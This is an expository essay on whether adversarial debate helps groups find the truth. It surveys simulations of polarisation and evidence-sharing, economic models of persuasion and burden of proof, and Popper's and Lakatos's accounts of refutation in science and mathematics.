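Kopecky (2025) concludes in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures* that polarisation among people isn't by itself evidence that any of them is reasoning badly. His agents can polarise even though they never contradict themselves and always give up any position that an argument has ruled out. Handfield and colleagues have since used Betz's model to build a game in which the debaters try to win.

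The dissertation also reports a problem for groups that try to combine their members' positions by voting. In the bridge example, suppose one inspector accepts all three claims. A second accepts that there are lines, but denies that they are older than the saw cut and denies fatigue. A third denies that there are lines and denies fatigue, but accepts that any such marks would be older than the cut. Each position is tenable. If they vote claim by claim, two-to-one majorities accept that there are lines and that they are older than the cut, but reject fatigue, which is the one combination that the argument ruled out. In Kopecky's simulations, inconsistent majorities of this kind were strongly associated with the diversity of opinion in a group, but not with polarisation. Diversity helps a group to search, but it also makes it harder to combine the members' beliefs into a single answer.

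### Errors in good faith

Search can also go wrong because people listen to each other too soon. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins simulated each person as a small network made up of the claims the person holds and the links of support and conflict the person sees among them. Claims that support each other grow stronger together, and claims that conflict weaken each other, until the network settles on one interpretation of events. Hutchins then connected several networks so that confidence in a claim could spread between them. When the connections were strong from the start, the networks tended to settle on the same interpretation, right or wrong. Contrary evidence could then have less effect on the group than it would on a single network.

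A simpler calculation shows why the timing matters. Five inspectors are deciding whether fatigue (+1) or the lorry (−1) cracked the girder. Each adds their own evidence (+1, −1 or 0) to twice the sum of their four colleagues' opinions, and adopts the sign of the total as their opinion. Suppose the first inspector finds a misleading clue that points to the lorry, and announces it before the others have looked at anything. They have no evidence of their own, so they all agree with her. Each of the four then finds a clue that points to fatigue, but their totals are 1 + 2 × (−4) = −7, so nobody changes their mind. If they had all looked before talking, four of them would have started out favouring fatigue, and the first inspector would have joined them because her total would have been −1 + 2 × 4 = 7.

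The inspectors would also have done better if they had given less weight to each other's opinions. If each colleague's opinion counts for 0.2 instead of 2, the four who find evidence of fatigue have totals of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and change their minds even after the early announcement. The first inspector's total is then −0.2, so she still blames the lorry. The group no longer agrees, but four of its five members are right. Similarly, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025), in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, cite work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman on how a scientific community can benefit from some limits on sharing information, because they preserve disagreement.

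People might do better to share evidence instead of opinions, but they would still have to choose which evidence to share. Ulrike Hahn and colleagues built a simulation framework called NormAN to study this. Its agents pass pieces of evidence along a network and update their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under one sharing rule, agents pass on the evidence that best supports what they currently believe.

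People who argue honestly and reason well can still miss the answer if each shares only the fact that best supports their current view. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat start out thinking that fatigue and the lorry are equally likely to be to blame. They all know one fact that favours the lorry by 4 to 1, and each also knows a different fact that favours fatigue by 2 to 1. If the facts are independent, each of them favours the lorry by 2 to 1. The fact that best supports this view is the one they all know, so sharing it changes nothing, and they agree that the lorry is 67% likely to be to blame. If they pooled everything, the three fatigue facts would favour fatigue by 8 to 1, which outweighs the 4 to 1 for the lorry and makes fatigue 67% likely. If Ann had the job of arguing for fatigue, she would mention her fatigue fact, and Ben and Cat would each drop to 50% for the lorry.

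Politeness can have the same effect. Ann thinks her colleagues are convinced that the lorry did it, so she might keep her fact about fatigue to herself to avoid an argument. The other two might do the same. But blunt groups don't necessarily do better. Stein and colleagues simulated groups whose members have conflicting interests and are trying to work out which of three options is best for them. One option is best for half the group, another is best for the other half, and the third is second best for everyone. "Advocates" share arguments for whatever they currently think is best for themselves. "Diplomats" do the same, unless the listener seems to like that option least, in which case they argue for their own second choice.

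With full information the two halves would disagree, so any consensus means that somebody has misjudged their own interests. When agents began with accurate views of their interests, the diplomats were more likely than the advocates to reach a mistaken consensus. When agents began with inaccurate views, the advocates converged on a mistaken consensus, while the diplomats correctly ended in disagreement. Which style leads to fewer errors therefore depends on whether people's initial beliefs are accurate, which they can hardly know. The model is about private interests, so it may not apply to a question with one answer for everybody, such as what caused a crack.

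Trust is harder to fix. Erik Olsson's simulations (2013) give agents a credence in the disputed claim and a degree of trust in each of their sources, both of which they update whenever a source speaks. Suppose the councillor is 80% sure that the lorry cracked the girder, and he hears from an engineer he doesn't know. He thinks she is equally likely to be an expert, who would be right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who would be right half the time. If she blames the lorry, Bayes' rule raises his probability that she is an expert from 50% to 60%. If she blames fatigue, it falls to 34%.

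This is a reasonable way to treat a stranger, since someone who says something improbable probably is less reliable. But it also makes the councillor's mistake harder to correct. Had he been sure she was an expert, her testimony would have cut his credence in the lorry from 80% to 31%. Instead, his credence falls only to 63%, and he will pay less attention to her next time. A colleague who started out favouring fatigue would come to trust her more. Two groups that begin on opposite sides can end up trusting their own members and discounting everyone else. Olsson's agents can even come to think that a source is less reliable than a guesser, and then they treat her testimony as evidence for the opposite. Kopecky points out that trust is a property of the agents, so the arguments themselves don't ultimately drive this kind of polarisation. The councillor would need less trust to accept an argument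 he could check for himself, perhaps by looking at the rust.

### The dispute over argument maps

An argument map is a diagram of claims with the links of support and attack between them. The blogger Scott Alexander often receives grant applications for projects of this kind and turns them all down, although a map might seem to solve several of the problems above. It would show all three of Ann, Ben and Cat's fatigue facts on the page, for example, so nobody would need to repeat the lorry fact. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* explains why he rejects the applications.

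Alexander's main complaint is that real arguments rarely consist of premises that lead to a conclusion. "Lockdowns hurt the economy" may be true, but it doesn't follow that lockdowns are bad. That depends on how large the harm was, what benefits there were, and how to compare them, and someone who cared mostly about civil rights might reject the whole comparison. He also doesn't think that finding false premises would settle many disputes, since most people who have to give up a false claim keep arguing on other grounds. He gives the example of a panel on why people disagree about the risks of AI. Nobody had made a factual mistake or committed a fallacy, but some people gave a lot of weight to a theoretical argument that AI could improve explosively fast, while others distrusted such arguments and assumed that things rarely change quickly.

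Two people can draw the same simple argument map and still reach very different conclusions, because the map shows that an argument supports a claim but not how strongly. Suppose Ann and Ben both start with odds of 1 to 10 that some rapid change will happen, and both accept that a certain theoretical argument supports it. Ann thinks the argument multiplies the odds by 10, and Ben thinks it multiplies them by 1.5. Ann ends up with a probability of 50% and Ben with 13%.

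Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, a nonprofit that makes argument maps. She replied to Alexander in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, a post that the AI model Claude rewrote to imitate his style. She accepts much of what he says, including that the central disagreements are often about how to weigh different kinds of evidence. But she thinks he has the wrong users in mind. She sees maps as reference works for people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote on something tomorrow, much as a trial record is useful to an appeal court.

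Her maps are also much bigger than the diagrams Alexander criticises. The Society Library's map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear power station, has 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. It took about 8,000 hours of research and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. On Joyce's account, each of Alexander's questions about lockdowns would get its own place on the map, with further questions below it. The maps use more than twenty kinds of link and can include probabilities.

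Alexander seems right that none of this settles how much weight an argument deserves. If Ann and Ben write 10 and 1.5 next to their arrows, they can see where they differ, but they still have to argue about the numbers. Joyce has the better case on search. Nobody remembers 5,862 items, and a council member can't weigh evidence she has never come across. Joyce's evidence that maps are useful, though, is mainly that people have asked for them, including a senator, a think tank and a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions. This shows some demand for maps, but not that they bring people nearer the truth.

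## When opposed interests bring the evidence out

An argument map shows only the points people contribute, and people in a dispute often withhold facts that hurt their own side. Defenders of adversarial procedure reply that this does little harm, because the other side wants to reveal those facts. Economists test that reply with models of persuasion, in which informed parties try to influence a listener's decision.

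### One interested party or two

Suppose a judge has to set damages between 0 and 100, and the right figure is 60. The plaintiff and the defendant both know the right figure. Each may report any range that contains 60, so they can be vague but can't lie. Economists call evidence verifiable when a party can withhold it but can't fake it. Similarly, a seller may prove that a product meets one safety standard and not mention a stricter one that it fails.

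If only the plaintiff reports, she says the damages are between 60 and 100. A naive judge awards 80, the middle of the range. A sceptical judge reasons that if the damages were 70, the plaintiff would have reported 70 to 100, and so awards 60, the lowest figure her report allows. A vaguer report of 40 to 100 would get her only 40.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary when the listener is sophisticated in this way and well informed. But the sceptical judge has to know which way the plaintiff wants to push the award and what she could have proved. A judge who doesn't know whether a repair bill existed can't infer anything from the plaintiff's failure to produce one.

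Now suppose the defendant reports too, and says the damages are between 0 and 60. Only 60 lies in both ranges, so even the naive judge awards 60. The plaintiff's report of 60 to 100 guarantees her at least 60 from any judge who picks a figure that fits both reports, and the defendant's report likewise guarantees that he pays no more than 60. Neither party can gain by changing only their own report, so the two reports are an equilibrium. The judge doesn't need to know anything about the parties' motives to reach this award.

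Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties can make up for a listener's lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the listener is trying to serve the parties' welfare. In other settings, the listener needs both competing parties and scepticism towards them.

### Facts that neither side wants to mention

The two bridge engineers who worked for the firm that designed the weld kept quiet because they had the same employer. *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate* (Hafer and Landa, 2015) uses an example about a tax on investment profits to show that real opponents can also prefer silence. Libby wants a high rate and Rich wants a low one. The senators they are trying to persuade will vote on 18% against 38%, and then on the winner against 25%. As things stand, 38% would beat 18%, but 25% would beat either.

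Nobody has yet raised the argument about how a higher rate would affect anti-union private equity firms. It would lead the senators to a 38% rate if most of them are pro-union, and to 18% if most are anti-union. Libby and Rich don't know which group is the majority. Both dislike risk and prefer a certain 25% to the gamble, so neither makes the argument if the only debate takes place before the first vote.

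They behave differently if the debate can restart before the second vote. With 18% already out, Libby would make the argument then, since it could only help 38% against 25%. Rich expects this, so he makes it himself before the first vote, while 18% can still win. Hafer and Landa prove that, when debate can restart before every vote, there is always an equilibrium in which every argument that might change the result comes out before the first vote.

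A single debate is provably enough when there are only two options. A gamble between two options can't make both sides worse off, because whatever raises the chance of one lowers the chance of the other. A verdict of guilty or not guilty involves only two options, but setting a tax rate usually involves more.

### When nobody can check who knows what

The damages example also depends on the ban on lying. If the parties could say anything, the plaintiff would always say 100 and the defendant 0, and the judge would learn nothing. Emons and Fluet, in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, study the case in between, where a party can distort evidence but has to pay to do it, perhaps by hiring an expert who favours the side that pays. In their model the two parties never both testify. A party testifies if the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does if the evidence is close to what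 the arbiter already expected.

Even when every document is genuine, the judge may not know whether a party has handed over all of them. In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), an arbitrator sets compensation based on submissions he can verify, but he can't verify how much each party knows. He can no longer assume the worst about a vague report, because the party may know nothing more.

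The arbitrator can still learn something from silence if he knows which side is likely to be better informed. Suppose each side is equally likely to be right. The plaintiff has a 90% chance of holding proof of the truth, whichever side it favors, and the defendant has a 50% chance. Each shows proof only if it helps their own case. The arbitrator will then see no proof in 10% of the cases where the plaintiff is right and in 50% of those where the defendant is right. So when both are silent, the defendant is right five times out of six.

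The arbitrator should therefore put the burden of proof on the plaintiff, which means she loses if nobody proves anything. He will then be wrong only when she is right but has no proof, which is 5% of cases. If he instead investigates for himself, with a 70% chance of finding proof (the average of the two parties' chances), he has to guess in the other 30% of cases. He gets half of those wrong, for an error rate of 15%.

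Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, reaches the same conclusion in a fuller model. In an adversarial procedure, the parties make their cases, while an inquisitorial one relies on the arbitrator's investigation. Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof. Shin's 1996 working paper of the same title attributes the advantage to increasing returns. Each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of improvements in the arbitrator's information.

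In the example, if both parties had a 70% chance of holding proof, the adversarial error rate would be 15%, the same as the arbitrator's. Giving one party 90% and the other 50% leaves the average unchanged but cuts the error rate by two-thirds. But this gain depends on the arbitrator knowing which party is better informed. If he wrongly puts the burden of proof on the defendant, he makes a mistake whenever the defendant is right but has no proof, and the error rate rises to 25%.

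### What it costs to find evidence

In most disputes the parties also have to find and pay for the evidence. If the defendant in the damages case can't afford an expert, the judge hears only the plaintiff's range of 60 to 100, and a naive judge awards 80.

*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes a model of costly evidence by Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi (1996). Evidence consists of tosses of a biased coin, with heads favouring the plaintiff and tails the defendant. Both parties know how often the coin lands heads, but the jury doesn't. Each party pays for its own tosses and reports only the ones that help its case. The jury treats everything it hears as a random sample. In the numerical examples, the jury still gets the right answer, even if it starts out biased.

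This works because helpful evidence is cheaper for the side that the facts favour. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the plaintiff needs 1.25 tosses on average to get a head, while the defendant needs five to get a tail. Let p be the chance of heads, c the cost of a toss, and H and T the numbers of heads and tails that the parties report. If the award is a sum S multiplied by the jury's estimate, H/(H + T), each party stops when one more helpful toss would cost as much as it gains:

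Plaintiff: S × T/(H + T)² = c/p

Defendant: S × H/(H + T)² = c/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives H/T = p/(1 − p), so the jury's estimate equals p. With a fair coin, tosses at £1 each and £200 at stake, each side reports 25 results. If the jury is instead biased and starts as if it had already seen ten heads, the plaintiff stops after 15 heads and the defendant still reports 25 tails, so the jury again arrives at one half.

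Changing the parties' costs or the form of the jury's bias can overturn this result. If tosses cost the defendant twice as much, the parties report two heads for every tail, and the jury thinks that a fair coin lands heads two-thirds of the time. Botelho also describes a reply by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino (2000), in which the jury's bias multiplies the weight of one side's evidence. If every head counts double, the parties still report equal numbers of heads and tails from a fair coin, but the jury again concludes that it lands heads two-thirds of the time. Farmer and Pecorino found that in some circumstances adversarial evidence makes the jury's original bias worse.

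The model also implies that both sides search equally hard when their costs are equal and the jury is neutral. But a real lawyer whose early findings go against her client may search harder than one who is already ahead, which would make the evidence presented in court more evenly balanced than the facts.

For example, suppose that three-quarters of the facts in a case favour the plaintiff. Her lawyer looks into eight facts and reports the six that help. The defendant's lawyer is worried, so he looks into 16 and reports the four that help. The judge hears six facts for the plaintiff and four for the defendant, although the true ratio is three to one. The extra effort uncovered more facts, but a judge who only counts them will think the case is much closer than it is. A judge who knew how hard each lawyer had searched could correct for this.

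*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might hire two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to change a speed limit. She will raise it if she sees evidence only for raising it, lower it if she sees evidence only for lowering it, and leave it alone if she sees evidence for both or neither. Looking for either kind of evidence costs £1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. She can't observe how hard anyone works, so she can only make their pay depend on her decision.

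A single investigator who gets a fee whenever the limit changes has little reason to look at both sides. Looking at one side produces a change 40% of the time, and looking at both raises that to only 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because finding evidence for both sides leaves the limit unchanged. The fee has to be £12,500 to make those extra eight percentage points worth a second search, so the minister pays £6,000 on average for £2,000 of work. Even that assumes the investigator commits to both searches beforehand. If he can stop after finding something, he will, and if he finds evidence for both sides, he will hide the evidence for one of them. If each search succeeds more than half the time, a second one lowers his chance of being paid.

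Two advocates don't have this conflict. The minister pays one if she raises the limit and the other if she lowers it. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of winning (0.4 × 0.6), so a fee of about £4,170 is enough, and the minister pays £2,000 on average for the same work. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, adds that people who already care about one side are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. A road-safety campaigner, for example, would presumably accept less than £4,170 to look for evidence in favour of a lower limit.

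These models don't show that the parties should always control the search. Kim also studies litigants who have to pay for information, and finds that leaving expert evidence to them can make decisions less accurate than a centralised system would. According to *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination*, cross-examination also tends to increase errors if the side that called the witness can't question them again afterwards, partly because it affects how evidence is gathered. A plaintiff has less reason to pay for evidence if her opponent can discredit it and she can't respond.

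### Two arguments about five facts

A hearing also has limited time, so some evidence won't come out even if the parties have it all and want to use it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, ask which rules make the best use of a very short debate. In their model, five equally important facts each favour one side, and the side with at least three should win. Both debaters know all five facts. The listener knows none of them and has time for only two arguments. Debaters can't lie and can only mention facts in their own favour.

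One of their examples is a dispute over which of two television channels is better. An expert has judged which channel is better on each weekday, so there are 32 possible sets of verdicts. If only one debater speaks and he wins by showing any two good days for his channel, the listener makes ten mistakes, one for each set in which that channel has exactly two good days. A better rule requires both days to come from Monday to Wednesday, or both from Thursday and Friday. A debater with three good days always has such a pair, and only four mistakes remain. If both debaters speak simultaneously and each presents one day, the best rule produces five mistakes on average.

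The best result is three mistakes, when one debater speaks and then the other replies under these rules:

| Opening argument | Replies that win |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

The debater who speaks first wins if his opponent has no winning reply. He therefore wins when he should lose if his only good days are Monday and Tuesday, or Wednesday and Thursday. If his good days are Monday, Wednesday and Friday, he should win but loses, because his opponent can answer each of them with Tuesday or Thursday.

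Under these rules, neither Monday nor Wednesday counts as an answer to the other, so the debater who cites one of them first wins. The order matters, even though every day counts equally, because the listener also learns from a reply what the debater couldn't say. Someone who answers Monday with Wednesday has in effect admitted that Tuesday was bad for his channel.

People seem to make similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how they would counter a point about Tuesday if Wednesday and Thursday were both in their favour. About 69% chose Wednesday, although the two days were equally good evidence. In another question, 38 students had to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok with evidence that it had improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%.

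Debate's advantage over a single speaker depends on a complicated rule. If the listener can only use a simple rule, such as "answer an Asian city with an Asian city and any other city with another non-Asian one", the number of mistakes rises to seven. The best rule for a single speaker, which requires two cities from the same group, is about as simple and produces only four mistakes.

Debate does much better if a debater can make claims without proving them. Suppose he names three days that he says favour his channel, and his opponent wins by showing that one of them doesn't. If at least three days do favour it, he can name three of them safely. If fewer do, any three he names will include one that doesn't. This procedure never gives the wrong answer, and the listener has to check only one fact.

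### Stubborn jurors

Jurors sometimes have to infer what another juror knows from how long that juror holds out. *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) models two jurors who must agree on a verdict. Each has private information about whether the defendant is guilty. They take turns insisting on a verdict until one concedes, and both want to avoid delay. A juror who holds out anyway reveals that he has strong evidence, a strong bias or both.

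The hawk minds acquitting the guilty more than convicting the innocent, and the dove has the opposite preference. The hawk assigns a loss of 1 + β to a wrongful acquittal and 1 − β to a wrongful conviction, where β measures his bias, so he prefers to convict if the probability of guilt is above (1 − β)/2. With a bias of 0.2, this threshold is 40%. An equally biased dove has a threshold of 60%, so they would disagree only when the probability of guilt is between 40% and 60%.

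If the hawk and the dove both have small biases, making the hawk more hawkish can reduce both kinds of error. The hawk holds out longer for conviction, so the jury frees fewer guilty people. The dove can then worry less about freeing the guilty and push harder for acquittal, so the jury also convicts fewer innocent people. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues call the dove in such a debate "ambivalent" because some of the hawks who are about to concede have such strong evidence that he would rather lose to them.

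With larger biases or more patient jurors, the dove becomes "intransigent" and wants to outlast every hawk who is about to give in. If the hawk alone then becomes more biased, the dove gives way sooner and the jury convicts more innocent people. But if two otherwise identical jurors become more biased by the same amount, the jury convicts fewer innocent people and acquits fewer guilty ones. This may be a reason to limit lawyers' power to reject jurors without explanation, if doing so would leave a more polarised but balanced jury.

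Jurors may even vote against their own opinion. A hawk who would acquit if he could decide alone may keep voting to convict, because he can always concede later and will learn something if the dove keeps voting to acquit.

Small increases in bias improve accuracy but also make the debate longer. The model covers only jurors who would convict a person they knew was guilty and acquit one they knew was innocent. A barrister whose job is to win would keep arguing whether the defendant was guilty or innocent, so the other side could learn nothing from the barrister's refusal to concede.

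## Refutation in science and mathematics

Debates in science and mathematics have no deadline and no judge to close them, whereas a trial ends with a verdict even if someone finds a decisive fact the next day. Anyone may object to a theory centuries after its author has died. If debaters can refute false claims in any field, they should be able to do so in science and mathematics.

### What criticism can achieve

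Popper built his account of science on the idea that observations can refute a general claim but can't prove it. Suppose an engineer claims that cracks in steel girders always start at a weld. Five hundred cracks that started at welds don't prove it, because the next one might start at a bolt hole, and that single crack would refute it. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Nicholas Dykes has not replied to my criticism*, Popper wrote that no argument in the empirical sciences establishes a theory once and for ever, although refutations may occur.

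This asymmetry depends on the form of the claim. It is reversed for a claim such as "Somewhere there is a crack that started in flawless steel", which one example would prove and no number of failed searches could refute. Claims about probability are harder still to settle. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts, so even that run doesn't strictly contradict the claim that a coin is fair. Popper accepted this and proposed that scientists agree to treat very improbable results as refutations.

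In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he summarised the growth of knowledge in a short scheme:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

Popper's schema starts with a problem (P₁), for which someone proposes a tentative theory (TT). Criticism and experiment then eliminate errors (EE), leading to a new problem (P₂). In the bridge case, the first problem is to explain why the girder cracked, and the county's engineer proposes that an overloaded lorry caused it. The rusty lines on the broken face rule that out. The county then has the harder problem of explaining why ordinary traffic was enough to crack that weld.

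Popper claimed only that criticism removes errors. He believed in objective truth, but in "Normal Science and its Dangers" (in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, 1970) he denied that he or anybody else "has the truth in his pocket". He also wrote there that science aims at theories that get nearer to the truth, although his definition of nearness later proved faulty.

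Removing errors is sure to lead to the truth only if the list of candidates is finite and the true one is on it. In the SEND + MORE puzzle, S had to be 8 or 9, so ruling out 8 proved that it was 9. Scientists rarely have such a list. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, so infinitely many false ones remain even after a thousand refutations.

### Relying on a theory that has survived

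The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected in "Rational Prediction" (1981) that Popper had left people without any reason to use science. Someone about to drive a heavy lorry over a bridge needs to predict whether the bridge will hold. Popper advised relying on the theory that has stood up best to testing, but he also insisted that this record describes only the theory's past performance.

Suppose theory A is that steel keeps its present strength, and theory B is that it keeps it until midnight tonight and then loses half. Both have passed exactly the same tests. If Popper prefers A because it is more likely to be right tomorrow, he is inferring the future from the past, which he said science never needs to do. If he prefers it for another reason, it is hard to see why the driver should care.

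David Miller had helped to refute Popper's definition of truthlikeness, but he defended Popper on this question. In *Critical Rationalism* (1994), he agreed that surviving criticism gives nobody a reason to rely on a theory, but he denied that anybody needs one. The driver needs a true prediction, and a true theory will give one whether or not anyone can justify the theory. It is sensible to discard the proposals in which critics have found a mistake and act on one in which they haven't. A follower of Popper can also criticise theory B because it doesn't explain why steel should weaken at midnight.

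Miller's position is consistent, but defenders of debate who accept it must give up much of what they want, because on his view a theory that has survived criticism is no more likely to be true than it was before.

Other philosophers do count survival as evidence for a theory. Suppose a theory starts with a 10% chance of being true, a true theory passes every test, and a false one passes each test half the time, independently. Five passes multiply the odds by 32, from 1:9 to 32:9, which makes the theory 78% likely to be true. Popper rejected such calculations because he thought that a universal law has a starting probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. The calculation also doesn't separate A from B, since both have passed the same tests and their odds are multiplied by the same 32. Someone who prefers A has to give B a much lower probability from the start. So survival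 can support a theory, but only given assumptions, such as starting probabilities, that don't come from the tests.

### Which assumption to blame

Refutation itself is less clear-cut than the example of the bolt hole makes it look. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists rarely test a theory alone, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* illustrates with Newton's mechanics. Newton's laws by themselves don't tell anyone where a planet will be tonight. An astronomer also has to assume the positions, masses and velocities of the relevant bodies. If H is the theory, A the extra assumptions and O the predicted observation, a failed prediction has this logic:

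1. If H and A are both true, then O.
2. O is false.
3. Therefore H and A are not both true.

The argument does not show which of them is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted it would be. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to the position he had calculated. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's predictions, so Le Verrier again supposed that there was an unknown planet, this time near the Sun. Nobody ever confirmed one, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier couldn't have worked out by logic alone that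 an unknown planet was the right explanation for Uranus but not for Mercury.

Probability does better than logic here, up to a point. Suppose an astronomer is 90% sure of the theory and 60% sure of the extra assumptions, and treats them as independent. Her credences before the observation are:

| | Assumptions true | Assumptions false |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Theory false | 0.06 | 0.04 |

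The failed prediction rules out the case in which the theory and the assumptions are both true, which had a probability of 0.54. If the failure was equally likely in the other three cases, her credence in the theory falls to 0.36/0.46, or 78%, and her credence in the assumptions falls to 0.06/0.46, or 13%, so she will reasonably blame the assumptions. A colleague who saw the same result but began 60% sure of the theory and 90% sure of the assumptions will just as reasonably blame the theory, in which his credence is now 13%.

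The two sides can still settle the matter by testing the assumptions separately. If a thorough search of the sky shows there is no extra planet, and neither side doubted any other assumption, both have to give up the theory.

Popper therefore allowed scientists to revise an assumption to save a theory, provided that the revision made new tests possible. Astronomers could test Le Verrier's revision by pointing a telescope where he predicted the new planet would be. Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, turned this into a way of judging whole sequences of theories, which he called research programmes. Supporters of a programme refuse to give up the core that its theories share, but they are willing to change the assumptions around it. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if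 its supporters only patch it after each failure.

Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory during the decades when nobody could explain Mercury's orbit, even though the theory turned out to be false. Copernicus's supporters had to wait even longer for one of their theory's predictions to be confirmed. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year. Copernicus published in 1543, but astronomers did not measure such a shift until 1838.

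The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists can never conclude from Lakatos's standard that they should give up a programme, because a degenerating programme may always recover if its supporters wait a little longer. Without a deadline, critics have more time to find a refutation, but the theory's defenders also have more time to find a way round it.

### How much stubbornness helps

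Popper himself said in "Normal Science and its Dangers" that he had always stressed the need for some dogmatism. If scientists give in to criticism too easily, he wrote, "we shall never find out where the real power of our theories lies". For example, if astronomers had abandoned Newton's theory when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, they would not have used the discrepancy to find Neptune.

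He didn't say how much dogmatism is enough. The philosopher Zuzana Parusniková objects that he cannot give an objective measure of the right amount, so once he allows some dogmatism, he has no way to stop it from spreading.

Thomas Kuhn, whose paper Popper was answering, thought that scientists are dogmatic most of the time and that this is how science works. In what he called normal science, they take the current theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles. If a chemist fails to identify an unknown salt, her colleagues blame her and not chemistry. Kuhn argued that a field becomes a science when its members stop debating fundamentals, and that such debate returns only in a crisis. Popper replied that the normal scientist "has been taught badly", and that history doesn't fit Kuhn's account, because supporters of atoms and supporters of continuous matter had argued fruitfully since antiquity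 without waiting for either theory to dominate.

The historian L. Pearce Williams, writing in the same volume, offered a case that poses a bigger problem for Popper. Between 1870 and 1900, scientists mapped the spectra of the elements with increasing precision and refuted very little. Their work was plainly science, and it produced many true beliefs with hardly any adversarial debate. They may still have checked one another's work, since a puzzle-solver's colleagues can attack her solution without attacking the theory behind it.

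One solution is to consider the group instead of asking how dogmatic each scientist should be. Rowbottom takes this approach in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, where some people can defend a theory while others attack it. Kornfeld and Hewitt wanted the same division of labour for their programs, but somebody still has to decide how many people should do each job.

### A formula for solids

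A version of Duhem's problem also arises in mathematics. Mathematicians can't blame a failed proof on an unseen planet, but Lakatos (1963) showed in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* that they can escape a counterexample by changing the meaning of a word. He wrote the work as a classroom dialogue, with footnotes tracing the pupils' arguments to real mathematicians.

The class is discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that if V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, that is 8 − 12 + 6. The teacher offers a proof based on one by Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

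1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The total is now one less, which for the cube is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. For the cube it is 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. This removes either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

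The total was 1 all along, so it was 2 before anyone cut out the first face.

A pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the network removes a face but no edges or vertices. This is a flaw in the proof, but it doesn't refute the formula, which still holds for the cube. The teacher replies that the triangles must come from the boundary. The pupil then shows that removing a badly chosen boundary triangle can split the network in two, so the teacher has to claim that there is always an order of removal that avoids this.

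Another pupil, Alpha, attacks the formula itself with a cube that has a smaller cubic cavity inside it. Each cube contributes 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One classmate wants to scrap the formula. Another, Delta, insists that the hollow cube isn't really a polyhedron, and he makes the same kind of reply to each new counterexample:

| Counterexample | V − E + F | Delta's new requirement |
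|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cubic cavity | 4 | A polyhedron is a single surface, and this is two |
| Two tetrahedra joined at an edge or a corner | 3 | Exactly two faces meet at each edge, and nobody has to cross a corner to get from one face to another |
| Star-shaped solid | −6 | The edges of a face may not cross |
| Picture frame | 0 | Through every point there is a plane that cuts the solid in one piece |
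| Cylinder | 1 | Every edge has two ends |

Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Alpha sarcastically suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. The formula could then have no counterexamples, but nobody would learn anything about solids from it. Delta's definitions are also unreliable. Lakatos notes that the one meant to exclude the picture frame also excludes some ordinary solids.

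The alternative is to find the step at which the proof breaks down. For the hollow cube it is step 1, because removing a face from the outer cube leaves the inner cube as a closed box, which cannot be stretched flat. According to the philosopher Gregory Currie, Lakatos then makes the failed assumption a condition of the theorem, which now covers only solids whose surface can be stretched flat after losing a face. The picture frame and the joined tetrahedra also fail this condition, so it can replace three of Delta's requirements.

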